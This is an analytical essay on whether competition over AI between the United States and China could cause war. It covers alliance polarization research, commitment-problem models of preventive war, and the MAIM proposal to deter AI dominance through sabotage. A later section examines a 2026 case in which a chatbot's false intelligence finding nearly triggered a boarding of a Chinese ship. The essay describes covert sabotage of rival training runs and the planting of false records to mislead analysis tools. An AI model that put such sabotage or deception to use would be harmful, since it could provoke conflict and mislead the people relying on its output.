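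In the twentieth century, the major powers fought more when their blocs tightened (changes in the looseness of the blocs and changes in the amount of war had a correlation of −0.56). But in the nineteenth century, blocs tended to break up before wars. Wayman suggests, without being able to test it, that fear of war led states to leave their blocs and keep their options open.

*Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1978) also found that twentieth-century wars were closely linked to increases in the tightness of blocs. *Measuring Systemic Polarity* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1975) had found no relation between how tight the blocs were and how much major-power war began in a five-year period, so the change in tightness seems to matter more than the level. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation is that leaders become uncertain when the system changes, whatever form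 it had before. If so, the dangerous time is while blocs are tightening, before governments have learned how the new arrangement works.

But Bueno de Mesquita also found that the twentieth century had more war when there were more poles, which seems to contradict Wayman. Much of the disagreement comes from what they counted. Bueno de Mesquita included every state, so the growing number of independent countries made the system look more divided. In his data for 1960, Finland and Mongolia formed a cluster of their own, which raised the number of possible pairs of clusters from 45 to 55. This measure gave NATO no more weight than Finland and Mongolia. The 1950s are among the four least polarised decades in his data but are the most polarised in Wayman's. Wayman's choice of what to count fits the question of great-power war better.

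Zeev Maoz's *Network Polarization, Network Interdependence, and International Conflict, 1816–2002* (2006) found more conflict when alliances were polarised, but less when trade was polarised. Diplomatic ties may also matter. According to *Multiplex communities and the emergence of international conflict*, states that vote and speak alike at the United Nations are less likely to start conflicts with one another.

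These findings rest on very few great-power wars. Wayman's twentieth-century data include only about a dozen observations, and two of the wars were far larger than the rest. With so little data, a correlation of −0.56 is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong one. Taken at face value, it would account for about 31% of the variation in war. States also form alliances because they expect to fight, so causation may run just as much from the fear of war to the formation of rival camps, a problem Wayman acknowledges.

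All these studies measured conflict, not how often states misread each other. Rival blocs may fight because they misjudge each other, or because they correctly see that their aims conflict. The data give some reason to treat tightening alliances as a warning sign, at least since 1900, but they cannot show that members of rival blocs misread each other more often than other states do.

### Camps and supply chains in 2026

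AI power is concentrated in two countries, while the number of major nuclear powers has been growing from two to three. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the new nuclear order "more volatile" than the old one. It also describes increasingly strained American relations with China and Russia, and closer coordination between those two. Waltz's argument that everyone knows where the threat lies therefore only partly applies. The United States has to watch two rivals and judge how far they would act together. It may treat a Russian move as a Chinese one if it overestimates their unity, or be unprepared for a joint move if it underestimates it.

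Division into camps may also affect how governments interpret accidents, such as the break-ins by American AI agents in 2026. Jervis describes a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, in which American and German agents there behaved more provocatively than their governments wanted. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's behaviour was official policy. A Chinese official who knows that an American company built an AI agent could likewise assume that the agent's actions were official American policy.

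The Suez comparison is less reassuring for AI than for nuclear weapons. The United States could discipline Britain and France because it did not need them much, but it needs Taiwan's chip factories. That dependence could make it harder for Washington to restrain a Taiwanese government that took risks, although Taiwan depends even more on American protection. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

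The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, which is building up its own chip industry and already has leading models. If this continues, engineers and companies on each side will know less about what the other can do. Each bloc would then have one less way to correct its misreadings of the other. This matters more for AI than for missiles because satellites reveal little about software.

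But less trade does not clearly mean more war. Maoz's result on trade blocs suggests the opposite. Waltz thought it helped that the Cold War superpowers traded little with each other, because it gave them less to argue about. Wayman cites a study covering 1950 to 1976 that found no relationship between trade and military disputes. None of this evidence is about chips, which have obvious military uses, so it doesn't show that separate supply chains are safe. It does suggest that the loss of information may matter more than the loss of trade. The separation is also incomplete. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese model to investigate its break-in.

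### Does talk of a race create the threat?

American officials often describe AI as a race with China. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats the most competent people at most mental tasks.

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could provoke the race with China that it says is already under way. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But if Chinese leaders come to believe that an American lead would be decisive, they will have reason to speed up, and American officials will then take this as proof that they were right about the race. Jervis's work suggests that both sides would struggle to notice this loop, because each would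 think its own motives were plainly defensive.

China uses competitive language too. Its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). An American who already believes in a race to superintelligence will probably take this as confirmation, although a government can want to lead in technology without trying to build superintelligence.

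Lonergan finds that the American and Chinese governments both see military AI as an advantage to pursue and a danger to control. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation". Both governments worry about AI's role in decisions on nuclear weapons, but Beijing also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's security. The two governments can also use different words to describe the same meeting. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, China said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, while the United States announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence". A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the Americans had only changed the name or were announcing a plan to build superintelligence.

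Public statements like these are poor evidence of what either country's commanders believe or plan. A speech about winning may target voters or investors, and a paper about the risks of military AI may be an attempt to slow a rival down. Each side has to decide which of the other's statements to take seriously, and Jervis would expect it to choose the ones that match what it already thinks.

Some of the rivalry would exist whatever anyone said. China claims Taiwan and the United States sells Taiwan weapons, and changing the language would not settle that dispute. Waltz similarly blamed the Cold War on the existence of two great powers, each bound to fear the other, rather than on the mistakes or bad motives of either.

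Jervis made a related objection to writers in the 1960s who saw the Cold War as a spiral of misperception. Their argument assumed that the Soviet Union was basically defensive, but they offered little or no evidence for this. The argument about race talk has the same weakness. It is strongest if China would be content with less than dominance in AI, and that is one of the things the two governments are most likely to misjudge.

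Blaming conflict on misunderstanding too readily can also be dangerous. In the 1930s, many people in Britain and France thought that misunderstandings had largely caused the First World War and that patient diplomacy could have prevented it. Jervis thinks this belief partly explains how their governments responded to Hitler.

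## When does a gap in AI power tempt states to fight early?

The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses Britain's entry into war in 1939 to show that learning more about a rival can bring war closer. After German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia that March, British leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted and more willing to fight over it, so misunderstanding him was not why Britain went to war. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, considered what would follow if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, and wrote, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

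A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead in AI may prefer war now to the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it has judged the rival's progress correctly. If it has judged wrongly, the war would be a miscalculation.

### Why fight when a bargain would cost less?

War destroys things, so two states that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and each would lose 0.1 in the fighting whoever won. War is then worth 0.4 to each side, and any division that gives both more than 0.4 is better. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops governments from finding such a deal. He thought the usual explanations, such as the lack of a world government or the expectation of a profitable victory,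 did not answer this.

Fearon attributes war partly to secrecy. Governments know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reason to exaggerate. A state that mistakes a real threat for a bluff will offer too little. The other main cause he gives is the commitment problem. He also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, but found them a less convincing cause of war because states can trade other favours, take turns or even draw lots. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to AI and finds the commitment problem more worrying than secrecy.

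Powell explains how shifting power creates a commitment problem. A state that is weak today but expects to be strong tomorrow has to offer a rival that is strong today enough to keep it from attacking. It can make some concessions now, but it can only promise the rest, and once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. If the shift is large and fast enough, everything it can credibly offer is worth less than what the rival could take by force.

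According to Fearon, a declining state fears the peace it would have to accept after its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not fear an invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have gained a great deal of power over the price of oil.

### A two-period example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. If they fight now, the winner takes both. War does 0.1 worth of damage to the declining state whenever it happens. That state has a 0.8 chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to it.

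The value of peace to the declining state depends on how far its chances of winning a war fall. If they fall to 0.2, a later war over the second prize would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, and the rising state, which makes the offers, will then offer no more than that. Even if the rising state gives up all of today's prize, peace yields at most 1.1. If the declining state's chances fall only to 0.7, it can count on 0.6 later, and peace can yield up to 1.6.

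| Chance of winning later | Fighting now | Most that peace can yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (large shift) | 1.5 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| 0.7 (small shift) | 1.5 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |

Now suppose the declining state is unsure which future is coming and gives the large shift a probability of q. Peace then yields at most 1.6 − 0.5q on average. If q is above 20%, that is less than the 1.5 from fighting, so the state fights.

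Suppose the rival's AI programme will bring only the small shift, but the declining state's intelligence service sees a 30% chance of a leap. The government expects at most 1.45 from peace and 1.5 from war, so it goes to war, when peace could have given it 1.6. The rising state may know that its programme is disappointing, but it would say so in either case, so the declining state has little reason to believe it. Overestimating the chance of an AI leap could therefore be enough to cause a war, even if leaders don't think the leap is likely.

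The 20% figure depends on the assumptions. One is that the rising state makes the offers and keeps everything that peace saves. If the declining state made the later offer instead, and war would also cost the rising state 0.1, the declining state could get 0.3 after a large shift and 0.8 after a small one, which would raise the threshold to 60%. Another assumption is that the declining state values the later prize as much as the first. If it valued the later prize only half as much, and the rising state still made the offers, it would fight only above 80%. Leaders who expect to be out of office by then may value the later prize even less.

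Raising the cost of war discourages early fighting less than one might expect. If the cost rises from 0.1 to 0.2, fighting today becomes less attractive to the declining state, but that state will also be able to demand less later because its threat to fight will be weaker. In the case of the large shift, it would prefer peace only if war cost it more than 0.6.

Powell gives a more general rule, which assumes many periods and governments that care about the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to drop by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth, the drop has to exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, the drop would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. A nuclear war between great powers would probably destroy more than half, so a government that expected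 one could not justify a preventive attack this way. It might still be tempted if it thought it could keep the war small.

Some concessions make the problem worse because what the states are bargaining over is itself a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Whoever gets such a place becomes stronger and can ask for more. Fearon showed that states can still avoid war by giving ground in small steps, if each step shifts the balance of power only slightly. In Powell's version, a big enough shift at a single point leads to war. Advanced chips may work like such territory. If every shipment makes a country a little stronger, governments can bargain over the next one. But if a certain number of chips would set off a burst of AI progress, one more shipment could upset the balance, and nobody knows what that number is.

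Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, and therefore how such a war could end. Unless one side destroys the other, the loser may recover and the same fear will return. This is a practical worry for AI because a country can rebuild a bombed data centre.

Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that weak, rising states have also started wars, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. In Fearon's and Powell's models, such states should wait until they are stronger. But Japan attacked in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. A rising state can come to expect decline if a rival controls something it needs. This is a reason to take Chinese anxiety about American chip controls seriously, even though China's position is very different from Japan's.

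### Is inequality itself dangerous?

The danger in the example comes from a change in power, while much of the older debate was about how power is distributed at a given moment. Balance-of-power theorists expect the most danger when one state is far stronger than the rest, because the others can't stop it. Power-transition theorists, following A.F.K. Organski's work in the 1950s, expect the most danger near parity, when a dissatisfied challenger is catching up with the leading state and each can hope to win.

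J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey tested both ideas in 1972. They measured how concentrated population, industry and military strength were among the major powers between 1820 and 1965, then compared this with the amount of war that followed. When a few states held most of the power, there was more war in the nineteenth century but less in the twentieth. They suggested that uncertainty about who would win might have made leaders cautious in the first period and reckless in the second, but they guessed this after seeing the results. With so few great-power wars to study, the reversal may also be due to chance.

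Powell's model suggests why neither pattern should hold everywhere. A state wants to change the status quo by force when it expects to get more from war than it already has. A state with a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize can expect to get 0.27 of the prize by fighting. It is content if it holds 0.3 of the prize, but would rather fight if it holds 0.2. A weak state with a small share may be satisfied, and so may two equal states that hold half each. Problems arise when states' shares no longer match their power, and they are hardest to solve when the mismatch appears quickly.

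The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. By this reasoning, that lead is not in itself a reason for war, and China has lived with it for years. The lead would become more dangerous if computing power began to produce military strength much faster than before, because China could then see itself as the declining state. The United States could see itself that way if it came to believe its lead was about to disappear, which would also make war more likely.

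### When states have struck and when they have held back

Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in history than pre-emptive ones. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing power, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon argues that nobody would have believed a promise it could break once it was stronger. Even so, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them much more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

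The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that a false belief about a rival's weapons can be enough to tempt states to fight early. The American and British governments argued that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was working towards a nuclear one. After the invasion, their inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Historians disagree about how much the weapons mattered to the decision, but leaders justified the war with a mistaken estimate of future danger.

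Israel has attacked nuclear sites on a smaller scale, bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Neither attack led to a war. But the 1981 attack did not remove Iraq's reasons for wanting a bomb, and Iraq then began a larger and more secret weapons programme.

The United States considered attacking two much bigger countries and held back both times. After 1945, some Americans wanted to use the country's nuclear monopoly before the Soviet Union could end it. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, although historians disagree about whether he wanted war or only the threat of it. In August 1950, US Navy secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. NSC-68, a major policy review that year, rejected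 preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender.

In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow raised the Chinese nuclear programme with Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting against it. American officials studied air strikes and sabotage. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later. A State Department study had concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage from an attack. In 1969 the Soviet Union asked how others would react to a strike on China, which by then had nuclear weapons, but it did not attack either.

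These cases suggest that governments have struck when the target was weak and could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and held back when an attack looked likely to bring heavy losses or unlikely to settle anything. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so past behaviour suggests restraint. But the Chinese bomb of 1964 looked like a small shift in power, and no nuclear power has yet believed that a rival was about to make its deterrent useless.

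### Could AI bring a decisive lead?

The most extreme fear about an AI leap is that it will bring a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that anyone who believes AI will provide such an advantage has a motive for preventive war, especially if the likely winner cannot credibly promise not to use the advantage.

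*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how the lead might come about. A developer could build an AI system that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, then run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The first state to reach that pace might then find what the paper calls a superweapon. A cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure would give the state great power over others but leave nuclear deterrence in place. A way to locate every submarine or stop every missile would also remove its rivals' nuclear deterrent.

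So far there is no sign of such a weapon. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warned that other countries would hide one. The cryptography findings of 2026 come closest to being an exception.

Leads in powerful technology have also tended to be short. The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, less than a year after the first American test. In AI, the best Chinese models have nearly caught up with the American ones on one public leaderboard. But none of these leads was self-reinforcing. If AI came to do most AI research, a country six months behind might fall further behind, and past gaps would be a poor guide.

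In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a set of essays for the research institute RAND, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how worrying this is. In one essay, Fearon doubts that AI will cancel the effects of nuclear weapons. He argues that before 1945 a country like North Korea, with 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had another as an ally. Now North Korea can deter an invasion by itself, and the United States, despite having thousands more warheads, has not been able to make it give up its own.

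Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. AI would make an army stronger, but that would not decide who wins this kind of contest. Fearon also thinks some things will remain beyond any machine, such as predicting a general's line of attack when the general chooses it by tossing a coin in private. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another, which gives a rival time to respond.

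This is a strong argument against the belief that an AI lead would let one nuclear power conquer another, but it is weaker against the belief that a lead would bring smaller gains. Fearon accepts that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China in the opening stages of an attack on Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to dismiss superintelligence because nobody can say what it could do. They argue that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine.

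Governments may still act on a belief that Fearon would think mistaken. In another of the RAND essays, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of AI, whether or not they are right. He advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential, but admits that the American government has little control over such claims, because companies have strong reasons to impress investors.

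Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage draw opposite conclusions about the speed of AI progress. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long approach to artificial general intelligence, when nobody is sure what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the problem because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. The two-period example partly supports both views. A shorter period of doubt leaves less time for a state to act on a mistaken 30% estimate, but faster progress also concentrates more of the shift in power in a single period, which Powell found dangerous.

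The declining state in the example could also be an AI leader that expects its rivals to catch up soon. Mueller notes that preventive attack might appeal to a state that already had advanced AI and wanted to keep its advantage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, are less worried because they expect leads to be too short and too uncertain for anyone to risk a dramatic move. That seems right for an invasion, which takes months to prepare, but less so for a cyberattack.

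### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the fear of a decisive lead could keep the peace. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals face danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so they will sabotage the project. The prospect of sabotage should deter any state from trying.

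A state could begin its sabotage by spying on a rival's AI developer, for example by breaking into its phones and office messages. It could then covertly corrupt data or slowly spoil a training run, and later launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Finally, it might bomb data centres or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the more severe steps are probably unnecessary. They believe AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage, because data centres above ground are easy targets and building them underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

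Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of an AI race see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that hold back get 3 each, but one that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with nothing, so both race and get 2 each. The threat of sabotage could change this. If a lone racer has more than a one in four chance of being sabotaged and left with nothing, racing alone is worth less than 3 on average, and holding back becomes the better reply to a rival that also holds back. The numbers are only illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs only to rank the outcomes.

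Deterrence works only if each side knows what will bring an attack. A nuclear test is hard to hide and marks a clear change. AI has no such event, because outsiders can't readily tell a dangerous project from a commercial one. If states set the line for an attack low, they will sabotage ordinary businesses, but if they wait until a system is plainly dangerous, they may be too late.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspection as a remedy. The threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand access to each other's facilities, and AI systems might check the work there and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing company secrets. This could help with large, known data centres, but it would help less with a discovery made in a small data centre. Inspectors would also need an agreed definition of a destabilising project. The paper explains the purpose of such a definition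 but gives no measurable threshold.

It is also uncertain how far sabotage could set back a rival. Mueller thinks crippling the American AI industry would take more than a few small attacks, because it is large and spread over many companies and sites. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Sabotage may ruin a training run but leave the researchers and their ideas untouched, delaying the project by months at best. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to attack repeatedly and at many points, including through insiders. They also argue that any fortified site would take a long time to build, giving rivals a chance to interfere. They want states to agree not to protect their projects too well, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. Mueller objects that private companies own most of the American industry and are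 unlikely to leave it open to attack to reassure Beijing.

The threat of retaliation can deter sabotage, but it is weaker when the victim may fail to identify the attacker. In the two-period example, sabotage that kept the declining state's chance of winning at 0.8 would raise what it gets later from 0.1 to 0.7, a gain of 0.6. If sabotage works half the time, the expected gain is 0.3, and the state will try it unless it expects to lose more than that through retaliation. A response that inflicts a loss of 0.5 is enough to deter the state if the victim is certain to identify it. If the victim has only a 40% chance of doing so, the expected loss is 0.2, and the state will go ahead with the sabotage.

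So sabotage is more attractive when it is easier to deny. Mueller adds that a threat to retaliate with sabotage may not frighten a state that is losing the race, since it would gladly lose its own weaker AI programme if its rival lost its programme too. Harsher threats are hard to believe, because few people would expect a government to start a war over a spoiled training run. But at some point between a spoiled run and a missile strike, a government would go to war, and neither side may know where that point is.

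*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that rivals spell out the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a wider war, and that they build data centres far from cities. But the paper also recommends covert attacks, because training runs are unpredictable and their failures can pass for accidents. Such attacks would make misunderstandings harder to avoid, because any failed run might then be sabotage. A government whose most important project had collapsed for ordinary technical reasons could blame its rival, and the rival could not prove that it had done nothing.

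Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power normally retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. MAIM lacks that safeguard because it requires a state to act beforehand, on an estimate of what another country's software will soon be able to do. MAIM may still discourage an open, Manhattan Project-style bid for dominance, which satellites could detect and which would alarm other states. It is much less suited to deterring the gradual, commercial progress that has produced the leading models so far.

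China might not want to sabotage American AI. Mueller suggests that it could be content to follow closely behind and put the technology to better use, in which case its spies would want to copy American work rather than damage it. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would lower the risk of preventive war for now, but an unmistakable leap in AI could then catch them unprepared and leave them little time to think.

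### States with little AI of their own

Most states can't hope to lead in AI and have no means of sabotaging those that do. They can buy access to a leader's AI, rely on a leader for protection, or look for weapons that make the gap matter less.

Buying access to foreign AI is the easiest course and may be enough for hospitals and tax offices. For military uses, it leaves a state dependent on decisions made abroad. Foreign customers had no say, for example, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A supplier could cut off service during a crisis, or the customer could fear that it would. The customer also faces a smaller version of the commitment problem, because a great power can break a contract if doing so later becomes useful. Models with downloadable weights reduce the danger, because the supplier cannot switch off a copy running on the country's own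 computers. The country still needs chips and people who can maintain the system.

A patron offers protection as well as technology, but states that accept are often drawn into its quarrels. The more states take a patron, the more the world divides into camps. MAIM would add a risk for a small country that hosts a great power's data centres. The data centres would bring investment and perhaps a firmer promise of defence, but they would also be targets, and a rival might think it safer to attack them there than on the great power's own soil.

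Cheaper weapons give a weak state more independence. Ukraine has used drones to hold off a much larger army, and in 2025 it smuggled some deep into Russia to attack airfields. Fearon expects AI to help defenders more than attackers on the whole, because an invading army has to cross open ground where better sensors can find it. That would help small states, but it is a forecast, and Nagorno-Karabakh shows that a state which adopts new weapons before its neighbour can use them to take land.

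Nuclear weapons are the most effective equaliser, as North Korea has found, but also the most dangerous to acquire. A state that starts a nuclear programme because it fears falling behind in AI signals a large future shift in power while it is still too weak to defend itself. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all attacked at that stage of their nuclear programmes.

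## How can an AI error become a military operation?

To stop a nuclear programme early, a government has to know who is shipping what to whom. In the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI chatbot's mistake led to a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

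### The Chinese ship

The story comes from CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September and based on four unnamed sources. An analyst in Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, gathered from intercepted communications, and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), and the report circulated within the military.

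Commanders treated the report as accurate. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and one of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces this part of CNN's text. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped write it and found the mistake about the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship sailed on.

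The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying and did not say where it was bound. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The public accounts don't explain why officials took a second look. If a routine review caught the error, the safeguards worked, though very late, but if one person happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on luck.

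The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese government seems to have commented publicly since. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the case. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they refer only to a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning false output that appears factual. They cite press reports and add no evidence of their own.

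Many news outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their reports add no independent evidence. Some details changed in the retelling. A single CNN source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, attributes those words to CNN's "sources". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, although CNN credited officials.

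### How close was it to a war?

For the boarding to lead to war, someone would probably have had to die, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to refuse to back down. If each step had a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, the boarding would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a war. At three in ten for each step, the chance would have been almost 3%. These numbers are guesses, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of war is a lot to risk over a mistake about cargo.

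The United States and China have got through worse incidents. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days before the two governments settled the dispute with a carefully worded letter. The Wall Street Journal reported that in November 2025 American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized military-related cargo on its way from China to Iran. The seizure did not lead to a clash with China.

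A boarding in the spring of 2026 would have been harder to settle, because it would have happened during a war and the Americans would have found nothing. Washington would have had to explain that a chatbot had made a mistake, and Beijing might not have believed it. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had used outdated maps. China rejected this explanation, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in Chinese cities.

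### The Yinhe, 1993

The United States had made a similar mistake long before chatbots existed. On 23 July 1993 American officials told China they had intelligence that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking Iran thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which are ingredients of chemical weapons such as mustard gas. China denied it, and President Jiang Zemin gave his personal assurance. American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, which waited in international waters for about three weeks because it could not enter port.

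In late August, Saudi officials advised by American experts began to search the ship at the port of Dammam. On 4 September, Chinese, Saudi and American representatives signed a statement that neither chemical was on board. The United States refused to apologise, saying that it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources. It never publicly explained why those sources were wrong.

The Yinhe affair shows that human intelligence officers can make this kind of error without AI, and with just as much confidence. But China learned of the accusation at the start, and the two governments had six weeks to argue about it and find a neutral port. In 2026 there is no sign that anyone asked Beijing about the cargo before the aircraft took off. AI was only part of the reason for this difference, since commanders in a war are in a hurry anyway and a boarding party relies on surprise.

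### What did AI change?

The chatbot probably sped up the analyst's work. Comparing intercepts with shipping records by hand might have taken days, and a colleague might have seen a draft. CNN's account does not say how long the analyst took with the chatbot, so the time saved is an inference. But a faster report gives people fewer chances to notice a mistake, unless the organisation adds new checks to replace the ones it has lost.

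Schuler notes that the report's familiar format also apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. When people had to write such reports themselves, a clear and complete report was some evidence that the author had worked carefully. A chatbot can produce the same format without good analysis, so a well-presented report is no longer much evidence of care.

The most important change was probably that readers could not see where the central claim came from. A statement from an intercepted message and a guess by the chatbot can look the same on the page. American standards for intelligence analysis have long required analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from assumptions. If the report had followed them, a commander could have seen that no intercept mentioned nuclear components. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial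 Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI in many supporting systems, and not only in the nuclear command system itself, may give leaders false confidence in their information.

The mistake was also easy to believe because a Chinese ship carrying nuclear parts near Iran fitted what many American officers already suspected about China. They would probably have asked more questions if the same claim had been about a Norwegian ship. The division into rival camps may affect which chatbot mistakes people catch, even though it doesn't cause them.

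Nobody appears to have tricked the chatbot in this case, but an enemy could try. If analysts routinely let software mix public information with secret intelligence, a third party could plant false shipping records where the software would find them. Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that an American special operations leader warned, a month before CNN's story, that AI-enabled deception was making a large conflict more likely.

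### How much is a warning worth?

When a tool searches ships for a rare cargo, most of its alarms can be false, as they are for a missile-warning system in quiet times. Suppose that 1 ship in 1,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and that a tool flags 95% of those ships and 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 ships, the tool would flag 95 of the 100 carrying parts and 1,998 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged ships, or about 4.5%, would be carrying parts. A navy that boarded every flagged ship would board about 21 without parts for each one that had them.

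A second tool with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would flag about 90 of the 95 guilty ships and only about 40 of the 1,998 innocent ones, so a ship that both tools flag has a 69% chance of being guilty.

But if the second tool only repeats the first one's answer, a second flag leaves the chance at 4.5%. Partial copying is almost as harmful. If the second tool copies the first one's answer half the time and judges independently otherwise, it will confirm about 51% of the first tool's false alarms, compared with 2% for a fully independent tool.

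| Evidence against the ship | Chance that it is guilty |
|---|---|
| One flag | 4.5% |
| Two flags, second tool always copies | 4.5% |
| Two flags, second tool copies half the time | 8% |
| Two flags, second tool copies one time in ten | 28% |
| Two independent flags | 69% |

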